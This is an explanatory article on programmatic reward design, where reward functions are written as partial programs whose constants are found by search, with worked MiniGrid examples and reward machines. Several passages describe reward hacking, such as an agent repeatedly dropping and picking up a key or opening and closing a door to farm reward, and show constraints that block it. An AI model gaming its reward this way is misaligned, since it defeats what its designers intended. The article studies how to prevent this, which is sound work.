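# Reward sketches with unknown holes: writing reward functions as partial programs and searching for their constants

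## What a reward sketch is and what problem it addresses

A reward sketch is a reward function for reinforcement learning, written as a program with some of its numbers left blank. The designer writes code that specifies which events in a task should be rewarded or penalized. The blanks, called holes, stand for the amounts. An algorithm searches for values to fill them, and the completed program then provides the training signal. Zhou and Li (2021) introduced the method in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, and the conference version appeared in June 2022 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

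The phrase "reward sketching" also has an unrelated meaning in robotics. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2019), it refers to people drawing curves over videos of a robot to mark how far along the task is at each moment.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a, and the environment moves it to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. One run through the task, an episode, leaves behind a trajectory: the sequence s0, a0, s1, a1 and so on. The reward function attaches a number to every step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over the trajectory. Most training algorithms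 also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so that the return becomes

r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …

Zhou and Li train with γ = 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The reward is the agent's only information about what the designer intended.

The running example is DoorKey, a task from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds that researchers use as test problems. The agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid divided by a wall. It must pick up a key, unlock a yellow door in the wall and walk to a green goal tile. It sees at most the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it, and fewer if a wall or door blocks its view. The environment's default reward comes only when the agent reaches the goal.

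A reward that is zero at nearly every step, like this one, is sparse, while a dense reward gives feedback at many steps. Sparse rewards make learning difficult in DoorKey because an untrained agent moves more or less at random and has to complete the whole sequence of key, door and goal by chance before it receives anything to learn from. The obvious remedy is to reward progress along the way. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, says that such a reward should both drive learning effectively and avoid unintended consequences.

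### A sketch for DoorKey

Here is a reward sketch for the task, shortened from the one that Zhou and Li use:

```
reward for the latest step, given the trajectory so far:
    reached the goal                              ->  ?1
    unlocked the door                             ->  ?2
    closed the door                               ->  ?3
    picked up the key, door not yet unlocked      ->  ?4
    dropped the key, door not yet unlocked        ->  ?5
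    anything else                                 ->  0
```

This program differs from a textbook reward function in two ways. It reads the whole trajectory so far, not only the current state and action, so it can treat dropping the key before the door is open differently from dropping it afterwards. It also has five missing constants. Most steps still earn zero, so the reward looks sparse, but the agent now gets a signal at each stage of the task.

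Constants that look reasonable can reward the wrong behavior. In a made-up example, a designer sets ?1 = 1 for the goal, ?2 = 0.6 for the door, ?4 = 0.5 for the key and ?5 = −0.2 as a mild penalty for dropping it. An agent that solves the task collects at most 0.5 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.1. An agent that stands still, picking the key up and putting it down again, gains 0.3 every two steps. After a hundred steps it has 15 points, or about 9.6 with a discount of γ = 0.99, so the best policy under this reward never goes near the door.

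Zhou and Li point to this loop. It is a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The training algorithm worked correctly, since it found a policy with a high return, and the fault lies in the constants. If the penalty is at least as large as the award, so that ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0, the agent no longer gains from each round.

Too large a penalty for closing the door also does harm, because an agent that is still poorly trained and sometimes closes the door by accident may learn to avoid the door altogether.

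Reward functions learned from data have the same weakness but are repaired differently. Cabi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict reward from curves people had drawn, and found that early policies often exploited what they call "delusions", high predicted rewards for undesired behaviour. To fix this, they had a person annotate episodes in which the delusion occurred, then retrained the reward network and trained a new policy. They typically did this two or three times per task. In the sketch, a single inequality rules out the loop, but only because someone anticipated it.

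The amounts are also hard to set by hand because the right ones depend on how likely the agent is to bring about each event. In an abstract example from Zhou and Li, an agent can complete a task directly, with probability p1, or it can first trigger another event, with probability p2, and then complete the task with probability p4. Suppose that p2·p4 is smaller than p1, and p1 is much smaller than p2. The direct route is then better, but a learning agent will trigger the other event far more often, and a reward for that event can keep it stuck for many episodes with a policy that always takes the indirect route. Rewarding only completion avoids this problem, but if p1 and p4 are both tiny, the agent has hardly any guidance as it explores. The designer does not know these probabilities in advance, and they change as the policy changes.

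### Where the idea comes from

The word "sketch" comes from program synthesis, a part of computer science that generates programs from a statement of what they should do. Armando Solar-Lezama set out sketching in his 2008 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, *Program Synthesis by Sketching*. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, the programmer supplies a partial program and a separate specification of how the finished program must behave. A synthesizer then completes the partial program so that it satisfies the specification.

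Solar-Lezama gives the smallest example in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*. A function takes a whole number x and computes t = x * ??, where the double question mark is a hole. It then asserts that t == x + x, and an assertion is a condition that must hold whenever the program runs. The synthesizer must find a constant that makes the assertion true for every x within a given bound, and the answer is 2.

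The synthesizer starts from one random input and looks for any constant that works there, rather than testing every constant against every input. Suppose that input is x = 0. Every constant works, so the synthesizer might propose 7. A checker then searches for an input on which 7 fails and finds x = 1, since 7 is not 1 + 1. The synthesizer adds x = 1 to its list and tries again, and now only 2 works. Solar-Lezama calls this procedure counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It relies on the observation that a few well-chosen inputs are often enough to find a program that is correct on every input.

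Besides standing for a multiplier, a hole can appear in the condition of an if-statement, where filling it chooses between two pieces of code. Solar-Lezama uses three such holes to find the right order of assignments for swapping two variables without a temporary one. In a sketch for reversing a linked list, the synthesizer had to find which pointers to reassign and when, which took less than a minute on a laptop for lists of bounded length. He also notes that programmers easily leave out a choice that the solution needs, and that a partial program with no solution can be harder to debug than an ordinary program.

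Zhou and Li adopted the partial program and its holes from Solar-Lezama, but they could not adopt the assertion, a test the programmer can write down and the finished code must pass. No comparable test exists for the claim that unlocking a door should be worth 0.6, because nobody knows the correct output of a reward function. Their method is meant to solve this problem.

Zhou and Li also can't use programming by example, in which the user gives pairs of inputs and outputs and a solver looks for a program that reproduces them. Their examples are demonstrations, trajectories in which an expert does the task. A demonstration supplies inputs for the reward program but not the rewards it should output. They stress this difference, and instead assume that the expert was following a policy that is optimal under some completion of the sketch. They then look for constants under which the expert's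 behaviour makes sense. If the expert picks up the key once and goes straight to the door, that counts against any assignment of constants under which juggling the key would have earned more.

This is the reasoning of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behaviour it should explain. The main difficulty in that field also applies here, because many different rewards explain the same behaviour. A policy that is optimal in DoorKey under one assignment of constants remains optimal when every constant is doubled, and when every constant is zero, all policies are optimal, including the expert's. A sketch limits the candidates to rewards that its structure can express, but this still leaves more than one.

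### The problem stated formally

Zhou and Li separate the problem without demonstrations from the problem with them. The first, which they call programmatic reward design, has four parts:

- e, the sketch;
- ?e, the holes in e, in order of appearance;
- H, the set of assignments that the holes may take;
- c, a symbolic constraint, meaning a condition on the holes that any acceptable assignment must meet.

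The sketch combines constants, holes and the input trajectory using functions suited to the task, such as one that names the event in the latest step. Substituting an assignment h for the holes gives a completed program, l = e[h/?e], which takes a trajectory and returns a list of real-valued rewards, one per step. In the paper's experiments all the holes are real numbers, so an assignment for DoorKey's five holes is a point in five-dimensional space.

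The constraint c consists of simple conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each simple condition evaluates to +1 if the assignment meets it and −1 otherwise; "and" takes the minimum of its parts, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" flips the sign. An assignment satisfies c if the result is at least 0. For DoorKey, c can require that no hole exceed ?1, the reward for the goal, and that ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0. The constants from the example above, with ?3 set to zero, meet the first condition but fail the second, so the minimum is −1 and they do not satisfy c. If ?5 is lowered to −0.5, both conditions hold.

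A solution is any completed program whose assignment lies in H and satisfies c. This requirement is weak, and Zhou and Li say that meeting it does not guarantee an effective reward. For example, the all-zero assignment satisfies both DoorKey conditions, but an agent trained on the resulting reward would learn nothing.

Their second problem, programmatic reward design by example, therefore adds E, a set of demonstrations. To connect a reward program with behaviour, Zhou and Li define a probability for each trajectory τ under a completed program l:

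p(τ | l) = p(τ) · exp(l(τ)) / Z

Here l(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory, p(τ) is the probability that the environment's own dynamics contribute, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of two trajectories that the dynamics favour equally, the one with one more point of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. The expert in this model is thus allowed some slack, with better trajectories more probable and worse ones merely rare. The problem is to find a program l* that satisfies the constraint and for which p(τ | l*) equals p_E(τ), the probability of drawing τ from the demonstrations, for every trajectory τ. (Formally they also want Z to be 1, so that no rescaling is needed.)

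Exact equality is an ideal, because the exponential is never zero. Any completed program therefore gives some probability to every trajectory the environment permits, whereas the ten demonstrations Zhou and Li use in their main experiments give zero probability to all but at most ten trajectories. They also worry that the designer's sketch may contain no satisfactory program, whatever the constants. They note that a program with branches need not be differentiable in its holes, so one cannot simply follow a gradient to the best values. In practice, they settle for the most probable program given the demonstrations.

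### What the designer fixes and what the search decides

A reward sketch lies between a reward that someone writes out in full and one that a neural network learns from scratch. Older inverse reinforcement learning methods take a similar approach, in which the designer supplies features of the state, such as the distance to the goal, and the algorithm finds a weight for each.

| Kind of reward | What the designer fixes | What the algorithm searches for |
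|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | The structure and every constant | Nothing; any tuning is by hand |
| Reward sketch | The events, the conditions on them and the constraint on the holes | One value per hole |
| Weighted sum of features | The features | One weight per feature |
| Neural reward | The network's architecture and its inputs | All the network's weights |

The sketch and the weighted sum differ more than the table shows. In a weighted sum, each weight only multiplies its feature, but a hole in a sketch can also appear inside a condition. In Zhou and Li's full DoorKey program, for example, ?2 and ?3 together determine when the penalty for closing the door stops, so changing either can switch a branch on or off. Programs can also express reward machines, which are reward functions written as finite automata and are the subject of *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement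 Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022).

A neural reward requires the least from the designer, who does not have to know in advance which events matter. But no single weight in the network corresponds to dropping a key, so the designer cannot directly impose a condition like ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 on it. Zhou and Li give this as a main reason for writing the reward as a program.

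## Writing the structure of the reward program

Before the search for constants begins, the designer lists the events that matter in the task, writes a predicate (a true-or-false test) to detect each one, decides what the program must remember about earlier steps, writes the branches and places the holes. The search can later change the numbers, but it can't add an event or a branch, so a mistake in the structure stays in the finished reward.

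### The parts of a sketch

In Zhou and Li's grammar, a sketch e is either a single term u or a function g applied to smaller sketches:

```
e  ::=  u  |  g(e1, ..., en)
u  ::=  constant  |  ?id  |  x
```

A term is a constant such as 0, a hole such as ?3, or x, which stands for the trajectory so far. The designer puts together a family of functions for the task. Some are general, such as addition, comparison and if-then-else. Others are specific to the task, such as DoorKey's pred, which returns the name of the event in the latest step.

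Running a sketch on a trajectory replaces x with the trajectory and leaves the holes as unknowns. If the agent has closed the door three times, an expression that multiplies ?3 by the number of closings becomes 3·?3. This saves computing time. Zhou and Li's algorithm tries 16 assignments on the same batch of trajectories in each round, but it scans each trajectory's history only once because the scanning functions contain no holes.

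A completed program must give one reward per step, but the rules require little else. For example, a program that gives a reward of 1 at every step is allowed.

### The DoorKey program, line by line

This is the full DoorKey sketch, in slightly simplified notation:

```
 1  reward_fn(traj) =
 2    reward_fn(traj without its last step), followed by
 3    match pred(last step of traj) with
 4      reach_goal   ->  ?1
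 5      unlock_door  ->  ?2
 6      close_door   ->
 7          if ?3 * count(close_door, traj) + ?2 < 0 then 0 else ?3
 8      pick_up_key  ->
 9          if count(unlock_door, traj) > 0 then 0 else ?4
10      drop_key     ->
11          if count(unlock_door, traj) > 0 then 0 else ?5
12      other        ->  0
```

Line 2 makes the program recursive. It computes the rewards for all earlier steps and appends one more for the latest step. Line 3 uses pred to determine which event has just happened, and the branches below it give the reward. Reaching the goal and unlocking the door always earn ?1 and ?2, respectively.

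Lines 9 and 11 check whether the agent unlocked the door earlier in the trajectory. If it did, the key is no longer needed, so picking it up or dropping it earns no reward.

Line 7 multiplies the penalty ?3 by the number of times the agent has closed the door, including this time, and adds ?2, the reward for unlocking it. If the sum is negative, the penalties would outweigh that reward, so the program returns 0 instead of another penalty. For example, if ?2 = 0.6 and ?3 = −0.25, the sum is 0.35 at the first closing and 0.1 at the second, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.25 each time. At the third closing the sum is −0.15, so that closing and all later ones carry no penalty. The agent loses at most 0.5 in total, less than it gained by unlocking the door. Zhou and Li added this limit so that an unskilled agent early in training doesn't learn to stay away from the door.

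The predicates need as much care as the branches. If unlock_door fires whenever the door goes from closed to open, the agent can open and close the door forever and collect 0.6 each time. Under line 7, it incurs no penalty for this after two rounds. The predicate should fire only when a locked door becomes unlocked. Since pred returns a single name per step, the designer also has to decide which event takes priority if two happen at once.

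### Memory in KeyCorridor

KeyCorridor is a harder MiniGrid task with several rooms, all but one of them unlocked. The agent has to search the rooms for a key, unlock the remaining door and pick up a coloured ball behind it. It can carry only one object at a time, so it must put the key down before it takes the ball. The sketch has eight holes:

```
picked up the ball                              ->  ?1
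picked up the key for the first time            ->  ?2
dropped the key, door already unlocked          ->  ?3
unlocked the door                               ->  ?4
opened a door                                   ->  ?5 or 0
dropped the key, door not yet unlocked          ->  ?6
picked up the key again, door already unlocked  ->  ?7
closed a door, or another pointless move        ->  ?8
```

Dropping the key is a mistake before the agent unlocks the door but a necessary step afterwards, so the program has separate holes for the two cases.

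Opening doors is harder to reward because the agent must open some to find the key, but nobody knows in advance how many. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* describes two poor solutions. The designer could give every opening the same constant reward, but a negative constant discourages exploration and a positive one encourages the agent to keep opening doors instead of finishing. The designer could instead plan the agent's whole route and write it into the reward, but this is laborious and does not carry over to another map.

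Zhou and Li's program keeps a set of the doors the agent has opened. Each time the agent opens a door, a function scans the earlier steps to work out the door's position relative to the agent's starting point. If that position isn't in the set, the program adds it, so the agent can't make one door count as many discoveries by repeatedly opening and closing it.

The program also limits the total reward for exploration. Let n be the number of doors opened before the agent finds the key. A door earns ?5 only while

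n·(?5 − ?8) < ?2

and otherwise earns 0. With ?2 = 0.5, ?5 = 0.1 and ?8 = −0.05, each door uses up 0.15 of the allowance, so the first three doors earn 0.1 each and the fourth earns nothing. The penalty ?8 appears in the formula to keep the key attractive even to an agent that wastes moves. An agent that closes three doors and then finds the key earns 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, which still beats the 0.3 for opening three doors and never finding it.

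After the agent finds the key, the program applies a separate limit based on ?4, the reward for unlocking. Zhou and Li treat the two periods differently because the agent may have passed the locked door while searching for the key and would then not need to search every room again.

In the 2022 paper's version, the program also reduces the reward for finding the key by the amount the agent has already earned from opening doors. After three doors, the agent gets 0.2 for the key instead of 0.5, so the total for this stage is 0.5 however many doors it opened.

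The constants fix the limit, so it doesn't grow with the map. Zhou and Li say this helps the program carry over to larger environments, as long as the number of doors doesn't change too much. In a corridor with twenty doors, an agent that had opened three would get no further reward until it found the key.

### Revising earlier rewards in ObstructedMaze

In ObstructedMaze the agent has to find and pick up a blue ball, but most of the rooms are locked. Green balls block the doors, and the keys are in closed boxes. Since the agent can carry only one object, it has to pick things up and put them down many times. Moving a green ball might clear the way to the next room or achieve nothing, and the program can't determine which at the time of the move.

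Zhou and Li reward such actions provisionally and correct the rewards later. While the agent is still looking for the blue ball, it earns small rewards for opening boxes, picking up balls and keys, and putting them down, up to a limit like the one in KeyCorridor. When it unlocks a door, the program goes back to the previous unlocking, sets all the rewards since then to 0, and gives new rewards only to the steps that led to this door.

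In a made-up episode, the agent unlocks a yellow door at step 40:

| Step | Event | Reward after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Opened a box with a key to another door | 0 |
| 11 | Opened the box with the yellow key | Yes |
| 16 | Picked up a ball blocking another door | 0 |
| 18 | Put that ball down | 0 |
| 24 | Picked up the ball blocking the yellow door | Yes |
| 27 | Put it down out of the way | Yes |
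| 33 | Picked up the yellow key | Yes |

The program finds these four steps with simple rules that don't require planning a route. It looks for the box that contained a key of the right colour, then for the last time the agent picked up a ball from the spot in front of this door, the last time the agent put down a ball, and the last time the agent picked up this key. Once the agent has seen the blue ball, the program ignores these steps and responds only when the agent picks up the blue ball or picks up or drops a key.

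This technique requires the program to be able to change rewards that the training algorithm has already stored, before the algorithm learns from them. It also makes the reward sparser, which *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* suggests is a reason versions without it trained better in a larger maze.

### Holes as amounts and holes in conditions

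Most of the holes so far are amounts: an event happens and the agent receives ?1. If all the holes are amounts, the undiscounted return is a weighted sum,

?1·n1 + ?2·n2 + …

where each n counts how often the agent earned that reward. Doubling a constant doubles its contribution.

A hole inside a condition, as in line 7 of the DoorKey program, breaks this rule. For an agent that closes the door five times, with ?2 = 0.6, the total penalty changes as follows:

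| ?3 | Closings that cost something | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| −0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| −0.7 | 0 | 0 |

A harsher constant can reduce the penalty, and at ?3 = −0.7 the penalty disappears. The return is no longer linear in the holes, which Zhou and Li call a major difference from the rewards in standard inverse reinforcement learning.

This restricts the choice of solver. Methods that assume a weighted sum of features no longer apply. Gradient-based methods also work poorly, because the total penalty stays flat as ?2 changes and then jumps when one more closing starts to count. On the flat stretches the gradient is zero, even just before a jump.

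The designer can often avoid the problem by using a fixed number in the condition. Line 7 could read "if the agent has closed the door more than twice then 0 else ?3". The return is then linear again, but the limit no longer adapts to the amounts. With ?3 = −0.5, the agent would lose 1.0 for closing the door twice, more than the 0.6 it gets for unlocking it. A hole in the condition is therefore worth the trouble when the limit has to adapt to other rewards not yet chosen. If the designer already knows the right limit, a fixed number is simpler.

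Another advantage of conditions that compare holes only with one another is that rescaling the reward does not change which branch runs. Line 7 compares ?3 with ?2, so doubling every constant leaves the same closings unpenalized and the same policies optimal. If the line instead compared the total penalty with a fixed amount such as −1, rescaling could change the branch.

### Reward machines

A designer can also draw the structure as a finite automaton, a diagram of nodes joined by arrows. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced this form, called a reward machine, in 2018. The machine starts in an initial node and stores only which node it is in. At each step it receives a label for what has just happened, follows the matching arrow to another node or stays where it is, and outputs a reward.

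*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses a small patrol task from earlier work. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid divided into four rooms and must visit them in the order A, B, C, D. If the agent spends three steps in A and then goes to B and C, the reward machine moves from node u0 to u1, stays there while the agent remains in A, and continues to u2 and u3. If the agent goes straight from A to C, the machine doesn't reach u3.

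Zhou and Li show how to turn such a machine into a sketch by adding a local variable q for the current node and writing a branch for each node. Inside each branch, they write a further branch for each event that can trigger a move, and they replace every arrow's reward with a hole.

Going the other way, from program to plain machine, is harder because the machine needs a separate node for each combination of facts it has to remember. To record which of six doors the agent has opened, it needs 2⁶ = 64 nodes, while the KeyCorridor program stores the opened doors in one set. In DoorKey, the limit on closing penalties makes the number of nodes depend on the constants. With ?2 = 0.6 and ?3 = −0.25, the machine needs three nodes after the unlocking, for no closings, one closing, and two or more. With ?3 = −0.4 it needs only two. The designer therefore can't draw the machine until the constants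 are known, and the sketch is meant to leave them open.

Symbolic reward machines, which Zhou and Li introduced in 2022, remove this restriction. The condition on an arrow can be any predicate on the whole history, and the reward can be a formula instead of a fixed number. Both can contain holes. If no arrow applies, the machine stays in its node and outputs a constant, usually 0. The designer has to make sure no two arrows apply at once, to keep the machine deterministic.

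| | Reward machine | Symbolic reward machine | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a reward | An event in the latest step | Any predicate on the history | Any predicate on the history |
| The reward itself | A constant | A formula, possibly with holes | A formula, possibly with holes |
| Memory | The current node | The current node and the history | Variables and the history |

With these additions the diagrams stay small. DoorKey has two main nodes, before and after unlocking, and KeyCorridor has three: before finding the key, before unlocking and after unlocking. ObstructedMaze is the hardest task but also has only three, because nearly all its logic is in the formulas on the arrows.

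*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* directly tests the extra memory. With the same hand-picked constants in KeyCorridor, agents trained on a plain machine had achieved nothing after five million steps, while agents trained on a machine with counters made some progress.

Zhou and Li argue that programs are easier to read than large automata, but they don't test this on designers. A diagram of an automaton shows the stages of a task at a glance, which suits the patrol. Stages aren't enough for counting doors or revising earlier rewards, so a symbolic machine needs formulas that look much like code. The choice between a symbolic machine and a program is largely a matter of taste.

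### Why the agent may need a memory too

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action. Most rewards in this section aren't Markov, because the same action in the same state can earn different amounts depending on what happened before. Zhou and Li cite a 2021 proof by Abel and colleagues that no Markov reward can express certain kinds of task, so designers sometimes need non-Markov rewards.

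This is a problem for an agent that sees only its current surroundings. Suppose the patrolling agent is in room C. If it has already visited A and B, it should go on to D, but if it skipped B, it should go back. Its surroundings look the same in both cases, so a policy π(a | s) must assign the same action probabilities in both.

Shehab and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the agent see the machine's current node u as well as its own position s. The policy becomes π(a | s, u), and the reward is Markov again in (s, u). They also prove that if an optimal agent behaves differently in the same state after two different sequences of events, those sequences must lead to different nodes. The designer can look for such pairs of sequences by hand, and each pair shows a distinction that the machine has to record.

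The agents in Zhou and Li's experiments don't see the program's memory. In DoorKey, the agent may come across the key while the door is out of view. Picking up the key is worth ?4 = 0.5 if the door is still locked and nothing otherwise. If each case occurs half the time, an agent without memory learns to expect about 0.25, which is wrong in both cases.

Zhou and Li therefore trained two kinds of agent and reported the better result for each task. One used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from step to step. The other received the last four observations at once, which helps with very recent events but not with a door the agent closed fifty steps ago. Giving the agent the program's counters as extra inputs would supply the missing information, but the agent would then need them after training too.

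### Leaving out an event

The most serious structural mistake is to leave out an event that matters, though the constants can sometimes make up for it. Suppose the DoorKey sketch has no branch for dropping the key. The agent can then repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, earning ?4 each time. A very small ?4 still prevents this. With ?1 = 1, ?2 = 0.6, ?4 = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, another drop and pickup earns about 0.01 but delays the door and the goal by two steps. If they are ten and twenty steps away, the delay lowers their discounted reward by about 0.027, so the agent does better to move on. However, such a small ?4 hardly guides an untrained agent towards the key.

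Other omissions can't be fixed this way. Suppose the floor between the door and the goal has a wet patch, and the designer wants the agent to walk around it. Reaching the goal from the door takes 8 steps across the patch and 12 steps around it. The sketch has no event for stepping on the patch.

Both routes then produce the same events, except that the agent reaches the goal four steps later if it goes around. Counting from the door, the goal is worth 0.99⁸·?1 ≈ 0.92·?1 on the wet route and 0.99¹²·?1 ≈ 0.89·?1 on the dry one. The wet route is better if ?1 is positive, and the routes are equally good if ?1 is zero. If ?1 is negative, the dry route is better than the wet one, but never reaching the goal is better than both. The other four holes don't help, because the agent can earn the same reward from them on either route, so no assignment makes walking around the patch the single best policy.

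Demonstrations can't fix this either. The two routes have the same total reward under every assignment, so in Zhou and Li's probability model the constants don't affect which route is more likely. Even if all ten demonstrations go around the patch, the search can't find constants that favor that route. It still returns an assignment, and nothing in the constants shows that something is missing.

The remedy is to add a branch:

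```
stepped on the wet patch  ->  ?6
```

With ?1 = 1 and one wet tile halfway along the short route, any penalty larger than about 0.04 makes the dry route better.

A designer can check for this mistake before filling any holes by writing down pairs of trajectories, one good and one bad, and running pred on both. If the two lists of events are the same, or differ only in timing, the sketch probably needs another event. If the lists differ but the program still gives every step the same reward, the events are there but the branches need changing. Adding every conceivable event as a precaution creates other problems, because each one brings another hole to fill and possibly another loop like the one with the key.

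## Stating constraints on the holes

A designer often knows how the constants should relate before knowing any of their values. For example, reaching the goal should earn more reward than picking up the key, and picking up the key repeatedly should earn nothing. The designer writes this knowledge as a symbolic constraint, which sets conditions on the holes, and the search looks for an assignment that meets them.

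### The constraint language

Zhou and Li write constraints by joining simple conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Each condition compares holes with one another or with fixed numbers, as in ?3 ≤ 0 or ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0. The conditions don't involve the trajectory, so the designer can check an assignment by arithmetic alone, before training any agent. For the same reason, a constraint can't express a requirement such as "the trained agent reaches the goal within fifty steps".

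The +1 and −1 scores for the conditions combine by minimum for "and" and maximum for "or". Suppose a designer wants the reward for picking up the key to be either absent or large enough to guide the agent, and also wants to stop the agent from juggling the key:

(?4 ≤ 0 or ?4 ≥ 0.1) and ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0

With ?4 = 0.05 and ?5 = −0.05, both conditions in the brackets score −1, so the "or" gives −1. The last condition scores +1, but the "and" takes the lower score, so the assignment fails. With ?4 = 0.3 and ?5 = −0.3, the second condition in the brackets and the last condition both score +1, so the assignment passes.

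These scores don't show how close a failed assignment came to satisfying the constraints. A value of 0.099 for ?4 gets the same −1 as a value of 0.001, so a search can't use the score to choose which direction to move in. Zhou and Li's experiments use only linear conditions joined by "and", so the size of each violation is easy to calculate.

### The DoorKey constraints

The five holes in the DoorKey sketch are the rewards for reaching the goal (?1), unlocking the door (?2), closing the door (?3), picking up the key (?4) and dropping it (?5), where the last two apply only while the door is locked. Zhou and Li's appendix lists five constraints on them:

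| | Condition as printed | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | No hole exceeds ?1 | An intermediate event worth more than the goal |
| c2 | ?5 + ?4 ≤ 0 | Profit from picking up and dropping the key |
| c3 | None of ?3, ?4 and ?5 exceeds ?2 | A minor event worth more than unlocking the door |
| c4 | ?3 ≤ 0 | A bonus for closing the door |
| c5 | ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0 | Too large a penalty for closing the door |

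The first and third conditions rank the events by importance, though they allow ties. The fourth also keeps the agent from collecting reward by repeatedly opening and closing an unlocked door. Opening the door earns nothing in this sketch, so the agent could do this if closing it earned a bonus.

The fifth condition, ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0, sets a minimum penalty for closing the door, but Zhou and Li say it should set a maximum. The condition is the same as ?3 ≤ −?2, so if unlocking the door earns 0.5, the penalty for closing it must be at least 0.5.

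### Testing the constraints on sample assignments

A designer can catch this kind of mistake by writing down a few obviously good or bad assignments and checking which conditions each one meets. In the table, each assignment gives the values of ?1 to ?5 in order, and the last column reverses the fifth condition to ?3 + ?2 ≥ 0.

| Assignment | c1 to c4 | c5 as printed | c5 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
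| Sensible: (1, 0.5, −0.1, 0.3, −0.3) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Harsh on closing the door: (1, 0.5, −0.8, 0.3, −0.3) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Goal reward only: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| All zero: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| All negative: (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1) | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the first two rows, the printed condition rejects the sensible assignment and accepts the harsh one. The sensible assignment ranks the events correctly, cancels the gain from juggling the key and gives a small penalty for closing the door, but it fails because −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4.

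The printed condition interacts oddly with the program. If ?3 + ?2 is negative, the sketch's limit on closing penalties cancels the penalty. If the sum is zero, the agent receives the penalty once. So mild a penalty would hardly affect training, and the designer might as well delete ?3.

The most likely explanation is a reversed sign. KeyCorridor has a similar limit: opening the nth door earns a reward only while n·(?5 − ?8) < ?2. Its constraint is ?5 − ?8 ≤ ?2, which guarantees a reward for at least the first door, unless the two sides are exactly equal. The equivalent constraint for DoorKey is ?3 + ?2 ≥ 0, which guarantees a penalty for at least the first closing.

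It is unclear which form of the inequality the experiments used. In the conference version, Zhou and Li print only the first two constraints. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* repeats the inequality as ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0, again with the explanation that it is meant to cap the penalty.

The other rows show what the constraints still allow. The all-zero assignment is useless, but it meets all five conditions in either version. This is because each condition compares sums of holes with one another or with zero, so multiplying a valid assignment by zero or any positive number gives another valid one. The designer can rule out the all-zero assignment by fixing ?1 = 1.

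That still admits the third row, which rewards only the goal and so brings back the sparse reward that the sketch was meant to improve on. Minimum values such as ?2 ≥ 0.2 and ?4 ≥ 0.1 exclude that row. The all-negative assignment satisfies all five printed conditions, even though it penalizes the agent for reaching the goal and makes touching nothing the agent's best option.

With the fifth condition reversed and ?4 ≥ 0 added, the whole DoorKey constraint simplifies to three lines:

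```
0 ≤ ?4 ≤ ?2 ≤ ?1
?5 ≤ −?4
−?2 ≤ ?3 ≤ 0
```

This form makes it easier to see that ?5 has no lower bound. If ?5 were −100, an untrained agent that often drops the key by accident might learn never to pick it up. Zhou and Li worry about this effect for the door but set no corresponding limit for the key. A constraint such as ?5 ≥ −2·?4 would add one.

### What the key loop earns

The second constraint, ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0, does the most to prevent reward hacking, and its effect is easy to calculate. Take the flawed constants from the first example, with 0.5 for picking up the key and −0.2 for dropping it, and a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that is holding the key drops it now and picks it up one step later. This round earns

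−0.2 + 0.99 · 0.5 = −0.2 + 0.495 = 0.295

The next round starts two steps later, so it is worth 0.99² = 0.9801 times as much. If the agent never stops, the total is

0.295 · (1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + …) = 0.295 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 14.8

The goal is worth 1, and unlocking the door adds 0.6. The agent needs only six rounds, or twelve steps, to collect more reward than both combined.

These constants satisfy the first constraint, since no single reward exceeds the 1 for the goal. That constraint limits individual events but not their sum, so an agent can still earn more from many small rewards than from finishing the task. In ObstructedMaze, Zhou and Li limit a sum directly by requiring the reward for unlocking a door to be at least the total of five smaller rewards for exploring:

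?5 ≥ ?6 + ?7 + ?8 + ?9 + ?10

If each of the five events is worth 0.2, unlocking a door must be worth at least 1. The inequality counts each event once, but an agent can repeat events, so the program also needs a separate limit on how often it rewards them.

In DoorKey, suppose the designer lowers ?5 to −0.5, so that ?4 + ?5 = 0. Dropping the key and picking it up again now earns −0.5 + 0.495 = −0.005, a small loss, because the agent receives the penalty first and the award a step later, when discounting has shrunk it. Waiting longer before picking the key up again increases the loss.

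An agent that starts without the key also does better to keep it after picking it up. Picking it up earns 0.5 and dropping it loses 0.495, which leaves a gain of 0.005, whereas keeping the key would have left the whole 0.5. The designer intended the reward for the first pickup, and each later round of dropping the key and picking it up again is a net loss.

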